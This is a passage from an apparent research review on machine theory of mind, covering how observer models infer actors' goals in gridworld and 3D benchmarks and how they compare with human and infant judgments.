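| Optimal | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Optimal | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Optimal | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Imitation helped most when the actors made unnecessary turns and there were many goals. With optimal actors, the baseline was slightly better for two and four goals, as expected since it assumes optimality, but GAIL was better for six. The small differences are uncertain because each score averages ten problems and the results often varied widely between them.

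Cloning also took only about 5 seconds per goal to train, compared with 300 for the baseline. However, it needs recordings of the actor pursuing every candidate goal, so it assumes that someone already knows what the actor wanted in some earlier tasks. The training and test paths also came from the same fixed map and had the same bias. The experiments therefore don't show whether GRAIL could recognise the goals of an actor with different habits, or of the same actor after someone moved a wall.

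## How far results carry over to people and to richer settings

In nearly all of these tests, a single actor pursues one fixed goal on a small map that the observer can see in full. Outside these tests, an actor may want something the designer never listed, change its goal, or behave differently because someone is watching. The observer may see only part of the scene, or have to act on its guesses. Researchers have relaxed some of these conditions and checked whether people, including infants, draw the conclusions scored as correct in the benchmarks.

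### People watching the same actors

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, gave people and a model of human memory a task based on Rabinowitz and colleagues' mazes. They kept the same grid size, rewards and penalties, so each actor strongly preferred one of four objects. But the actors learned by trial and error over 500 episodes and sometimes settled for a nearer object of little value.

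The memory model follows instance-based learning theory, according to which people decide by recalling similar experiences. Each memory combines a situation, an action and an outcome. If the model met a memory at the times t′, its activation at time t is

A = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−0.5) + noise.

The model recalls a memory with activation A with probability proportional to exp(A / 0.35), and it values an action by averaging the outcomes it recalls. Without the noise, the model is about seven times as likely to recall a memory from one step ago as one from four steps ago. The researchers used standard settings and did not fit them to human answers.

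They defined difficulty as the distance to the actor's favourite object minus the distance to the nearest other object. The difference was at most 1 in simple mazes, at least 4 in complex ones and uncontrolled in random ones. The model learned from complete paths by 100 actors at each level, then predicted each actor's first move and final object in a new maze. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

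| Maze | First move correct (%) | Object correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55 | 60 |
| Random | 45 | 53 |
| Complex | 34 | 35 |

The margins of error are 8 or 9 points, so the model was barely better than chance in complex mazes. Nguyen and Gonzalez attribute this to the actors making more mistakes in those mazes. The correct answer was the object the actor took, so an observer that had worked out the actor's favourite was still marked wrong if the actor ended up elsewhere.

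The 198 human participants each watched 20 episodes. They saw half of a path, predicted the next move and the object, and then saw the rest. Afterwards they made predictions for two simple, two random and two complex mazes, all new to them. They were significantly worse at predicting the object in complex mazes than in simple or random ones. Their accuracy in predicting the first move differed significantly only between simple and complex mazes.

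The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between people and the model at any level, and they describe the two as well aligned. This does not show that the two are equally accurate, because the margins of error are so wide that the tests could miss a sizeable gap. People and the model could also have the same average accuracy while making different mistakes. Their training differed too, since the model had 500 episodes to learn from.

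People who scored higher on a questionnaire about false beliefs, perspective-taking and nested thoughts were no more accurate in the mazes. The questionnaire had only four questions on each skill, but the result does not support the idea that the maze task measures theory of mind in general.

Nguyen and Gonzalez also tested the memory model on a version of the Sally-Anne test with swapped objects. The model learned how often actors returned to the old location after swaps at different distances, and it predicted that actors would return after a swap they couldn't see. Actors that moved at random rarely returned, and the model wrongly inferred from this that they had seen the swap. No people took this test, so it doesn't show whether the model handles false beliefs as people do.

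### Goals that are not on the list

An observer that divides its probability among listed goals has to favour one of them, even if the actor has a different goal. Suppose an actor in the seven-cell corridor starts in cell 2, walks right to cell 4 and stands there because that cell is its goal. The observer's list contains only object A on the left and object B on the right. At β = 100, the two steps raise its probability for B to 98 per cent. Standing still is equally unlikely whether the goal is A or B, so the probability stays at 98 per cent however long the actor waits.

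Adding a "none of these" hypothesis helps only slowly. If it has a prior of 10 per cent and predicts random moves, it becomes more likely than B only after the actor has stood still ten times.

Another option is to generate candidate goals from the behaviour itself and weigh them by Bayes' rule, as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* does. In Gelpí and colleagues' system, a language model writes the candidate goals. In both cases, the observer can still infer only goals that are among the candidates.

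### Tests built from infant studies

An actor can also change its goal while keeping its preferences, for example when walls seal off its favourite object. Gandhi and colleagues included this case in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, or BIB. In one of the experiments on which its scenes are based, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach left for a ball and ignore a bear. They later looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though the movement was familiar. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

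Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and BIB uses prediction error as the machine equivalent. After the eight introductory trials, the observer sees an expected and an unexpected ending. BIB takes the observer's largest prediction error at any single step of each ending. The observer gets the pair right if this error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier trials, so an observer relying on appearances should score below 50 per cent.

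The designers also made the training data different from the test. The 28,000 training episodes show the necessary skills separately. In some, an actor walks around walls to a single object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. In the test, the observer has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each observer got right. The first three columns are the neural baselines from 2021, which borrow from ToMnet. Two predict the actor's next action and one predicts the next video frame. The last column is a Bayesian observer from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

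| Task | Actions, simple network | Actions, recurrent network | Video | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor keeps preferring the same object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to one actor | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| The favourite is out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Actors take efficient routes | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| Actors fetch a key only if they need it | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

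The simple network scored 26.3 per cent because it had learned that the actor preferred a place, so it predicted wrongly when the actor followed its favourite object somewhere new. The design was meant to expose this failure. The two recurrent networks (one of which is the video model) mostly predicted that the actor would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before.

The Bayesian observer estimates two things about each actor over the eight trials, how often it chooses each object and how efficiently it moves. If it starts with no preference between two objects and sees the actor choose blue eight times, a standard prior gives blue a probability of 9/10 in the next trial. If walls then enclose the blue object, the observer removes it from the options and expects the actor to go to the red one. It measures surprise partly by how far its beliefs about the goal have to shift,

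½ Σ |P(goal now) − P(goal at the start)|.

When blue starts at 0.9 and red at 0.1, a walk that clearly leads to blue gives a shift of 0.1, and one that clearly leads to red gives a shift of 0.9. The observer also takes account of unexpected changes in efficiency and of moves that its model can't explain.

Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the networks, because it read the positions of walls and objects from the data rather than the video, and the researchers wrote the rules for walls, keys and locks by hand. They also tuned its surprise measure on separate validation examples. The result shows that a planner and a sensible prior are enough for these tasks when those positions and rules are supplied.

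### What infants do on the same test

Gandhi and colleagues based the answers on earlier studies, which used puppets, hands and simple animations. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then showed the gridworld videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The main experiment included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each of six tasks.

The infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks, one in which an actor went to a new object after the two objects had changed places (p = 0.049) and one in which an efficient actor took a needless detour (p = 0.008). Both results had also appeared in a smaller first experiment. Looking times did not differ significantly in the tasks with a second actor, an unreachable favourite object or an unnecessary key, or when an actor that had always moved inefficiently continued to do so.

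These failures don't show that infants lack the abilities being tested. The infants had never handled the key, and infants in earlier studies understood tools that they knew or had tried. In the task with two actors, the new actor appeared only in the expected ending, so the infants may have looked at it simply because it was new.

Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficient behaviour even from an actor that was inefficient before. The evidence is thin, because the infants' surprise in the task with this actor was not significant (p = 0.12), and the conclusion depends on the lack of a difference between that task and the one with an efficient actor.

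The researchers then put the infants' looking times and the surprise of three neural networks on a common scale. The typical gap between infants and networks across the six tasks was 0.30 for the video model and 0.32 and 0.49 for the other two. An observer that was never surprised would have had a gap of 0.14, so all three networks resembled the infants less than that observer would have. The researchers didn't compare the Bayesian observer with the infants. It matches BIB's expected answers almost perfectly, but the infants showed no clear preference in four of the six tasks, so its high score is not evidence that it resembles an infant.

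### Obstacles that the observer cannot see

The observers in BIB see every wall, but an observer with a limited view can sometimes infer what it can't see from the actor's behaviour. For example, if someone jumps while passing behind a screen, they are probably jumping over something.

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, test this inference with 3D animations, in which a ball, cone or cube moves among walls, ramps, gaps and bridges. After the jump, the screen falls. Behind it is either an obstacle that explains the jump or something that makes it pointless, such as nothing at all or a wall with a doorway. The benchmark has three other scenarios:

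- In goal preferences, an actor chooses one of two objects, and the observer should expect the same choice when the objects move or the obstacles change.
- In action efficiency, the obstacle on the actor's route disappears or changes, and the actor should take the best new route.
- In cost-reward trade-offs, the actor crosses a medium obstacle for one object but gives up at a hard one. For another object, it crosses an easy obstacle but gives up at a medium one.

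In the last scenario, the observer never sees the actor choose between the two objects before the test. It has to infer the preference from

r(second object) < cost of the medium obstacle < r(first object).

Scoring works much as in BIB. The observer rates how surprising each video is, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher rating. Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate a quarter of the test trials, with ten people per trial. The average human rating was higher for the surprising video in every pair, and a single person's ratings put 91 per cent of pairs in the right order.

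Shu and colleagues compared an extended ToMnet with a Bayesian observer called BIPaCK. BIPaCK rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator, plans a path that balances the object's value against the force needed to reach it, and measures surprise as the distance between that path and the one the agent took. Both observers received the exact positions of everything in the scene.

| Training data | Extended ToMnet (%) | BIPaCK (%) |
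|---|---|---|
| All types of scene | 86 | 96 |
| The tested type left out | 63 | 94 |
| The tested scenario left out | 74 | 94 |

Even the network's 86 per cent is partly due to a shortcut. On preferences, it was perfect when a harder obstacle blocked the less preferred object in the test video, because it could predict the actor would avoid the obstacle. When both objects were equally easy to reach, it had to remember the preference, and its accuracy was 73 or 53 per cent depending on the type of scene. It also did badly with unfamiliar physics: when its training had left out scenes where the surprising path goes through a wall, it ranked those pairs correctly only 5 per cent of the time.

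BIPaCK's result is stronger evidence for inverse planning than many gridworld results, because Shu and colleagues moved the actors along hand-made waypoints instead of generating the behaviour with BIPaCK's planner. This mismatch caused some errors. BIPaCK sometimes predicted that an actor would walk around a low wall when the actor jumped over it. BIPaCK also depends on an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene, which an observer in a real room would not have.

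Nguyen and Gonzalez limited what their observer, a memory model, saw in a different way: they showed it a single move from each of up to ten past mazes. The model predicted that the favourite object lay in the part of the maze the actor was moving towards. It did considerably worse than with full paths, and about equally badly at all levels of difficulty.

### Actors that know they are watched

A planner that ignores the observer chooses among equally short routes regardless of what they reveal, but an actor that knows it is being watched can choose one that misleads. Suppose a green object lies five cells to the right of the actor on an open grid, and an orange object lies four cells to the right and four up. An actor that wants orange can go right four times and then up four times, which is as short as any other route. An observer that expects the actor to choose at random between equally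 good moves will be 94 per cent sure of green just before the actor turns. If the observer knew that actors who want orange always take this route, the same four steps would leave it only 50 per cent sure of green. A cooperative actor could instead go up first, which would rule out green immediately.

In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) proposed turning psychologists' tests of this kind of awareness into gridworld tasks. They reviewed 21 tasks for people and animals, covering preferences, perception, intentions, knowledge, beliefs and deception. In one, a child has to keep a thieving puppet away from a reward by locking a box or lying about it. In another, ravens hide food while a recording of other birds plays behind a peephole, and researchers check whether the ravens act as if another bird could see them.

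The paper's detailed example is competitive feeding, a test for chimpanzees. A subordinate and a dominant animal wait on opposite sides of an enclosure while a researcher hides food and sometimes moves it. The dominant animal's door may be open or closed at each stage. The subordinate then gets a slight head start. A subordinate that keeps track of what its rival saw should go for the food more often when the rival doesn't know where the food is. Labash and colleagues built a simpler version, in which the agent only had to consider what its rival could see at that moment. In the proposed gridworld, the agent would also have to remember what the rival saw earlier.

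Critics of the original test argued that an animal could pass it by following rules about behaviour, without reasoning about knowledge. Michelson and colleagues therefore included a version with several lanes and nine conditions, which no single simple strategy should solve. They planned to leave out emotions and non-literal language, which are hard to represent in a grid. The suite was still under construction, so the paper has no scores. Michelson and colleagues also warn that passing any one task would not show that a system has theory of mind.

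*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (2024) also goes beyond a single actor's goals to include beliefs and relationships between agents.

### Observers that also have to act

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) describes a gridworld game, SymmToM, in which every agent both acts and observes. Three or four agents each know some pieces of information and try to collect the rest. Each turn, an agent can move one cell and say one piece. It sees where everyone is, but hears only agents in neighbouring cells. It earns rewards for learning something new and for telling others something new. Once it knows everything, it can go to its own recharge cell, where it gets a large bonus and loses whatever it learned from others, so the exchange can start again.

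To play well, an agent has to estimate what the others know. If it sees the blue agent next to the green one but can't hear them, it has to judge whether blue has passed on a piece of information that green was missing.

The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning and compared them with agents that were told what everyone knew. The informed agents earned 127 per cent more reward on average than agents without memory. Adding memory raised rewards by about 60 per cent, and agents designed to track others' knowledge generally did better than those with a general-purpose memory.

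The remaining gap reflects both theory of mind and how well agents decide where to go and what to say. The researchers also wrote a simple strategy by hand, in which each agent goes to the middle of the grid and says the pieces of information it knows in rotation until it has collected them all, then visits its recharge cell and returns. When there were more pieces of information than agents, this strategy earned 92 per cent more on average than the informed agents. The informed agents already knew what everyone else knew, so their problem was making these decisions. A passive benchmark keeps inference separate from such decisions, but can't show whether an agent would use what it infers.

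All the agents in SymmToM have the same known goal, whereas MindZero's helpers, including those in its trial with people, have to infer a goal before they can act.

### True labels and human judgments

These studies score observers against either the simulator's record or people, and the resulting scores can disagree. Suppose an actor has taken six steps down a corridor that leads to both the green and the orange object, and the observer knows that half of such actors want each object. The right answer is 50 per cent for each. Another observer gives green a 95 per cent chance, and the actor then turns towards green.

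On this path, the confident observer has a logarithmic loss of 0.05 and the cautious one 0.69, so scoring against the true label rewards a lucky guess. If people who watched the same six steps gave ratings close to 50 per cent, the cautious observer would score better against their average. It would also score better against the true labels over many such paths, because overconfidence raises the average loss. A designer who knows how the actors were made can avoid the problem by computing the correct probabilities and comparing the observer's answer with those.

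Sclar and colleagues designed a test with the same kind of uncertainty. One agent has to tell another which piece it is missing, and two pieces are equally likely. An agent that tries one and then the other needs 1.5 turns on average. Succeeding on the first turn is luck, so only the average over many attempts is informative.

An average human rating of 50 per cent can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the viewers were certain of green and half of orange. People don't know how the designer chose the actors. If 80 per cent of the actors in that corridor wanted orange, the best answer would be 80 per cent orange, with an expected loss of 0.50. An observer trained on that population could learn this, but it would then agree less with people who had no reason to favour either object.

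People agree with the intended answers more closely on some tasks than on others. In AGENT, average adult ratings matched the answer key on every pair tested, so scoring observers against the ratings or the key would rank them similarly. In Nguyen and Gonzalez's mazes, people often predicted the wrong object, so a more accurate observer would match people's answers less closely. Some judgments have no true label, such as the food-truck ratings or the judgments about biased actors in Evans and colleagues' work.

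A designer therefore has to decide what the observer is for. A helper that fetches objects needs to know what the actor wants, even when most onlookers would guess wrong, whereas a model of how people understand each other should make the same wrong guess as those onlookers.
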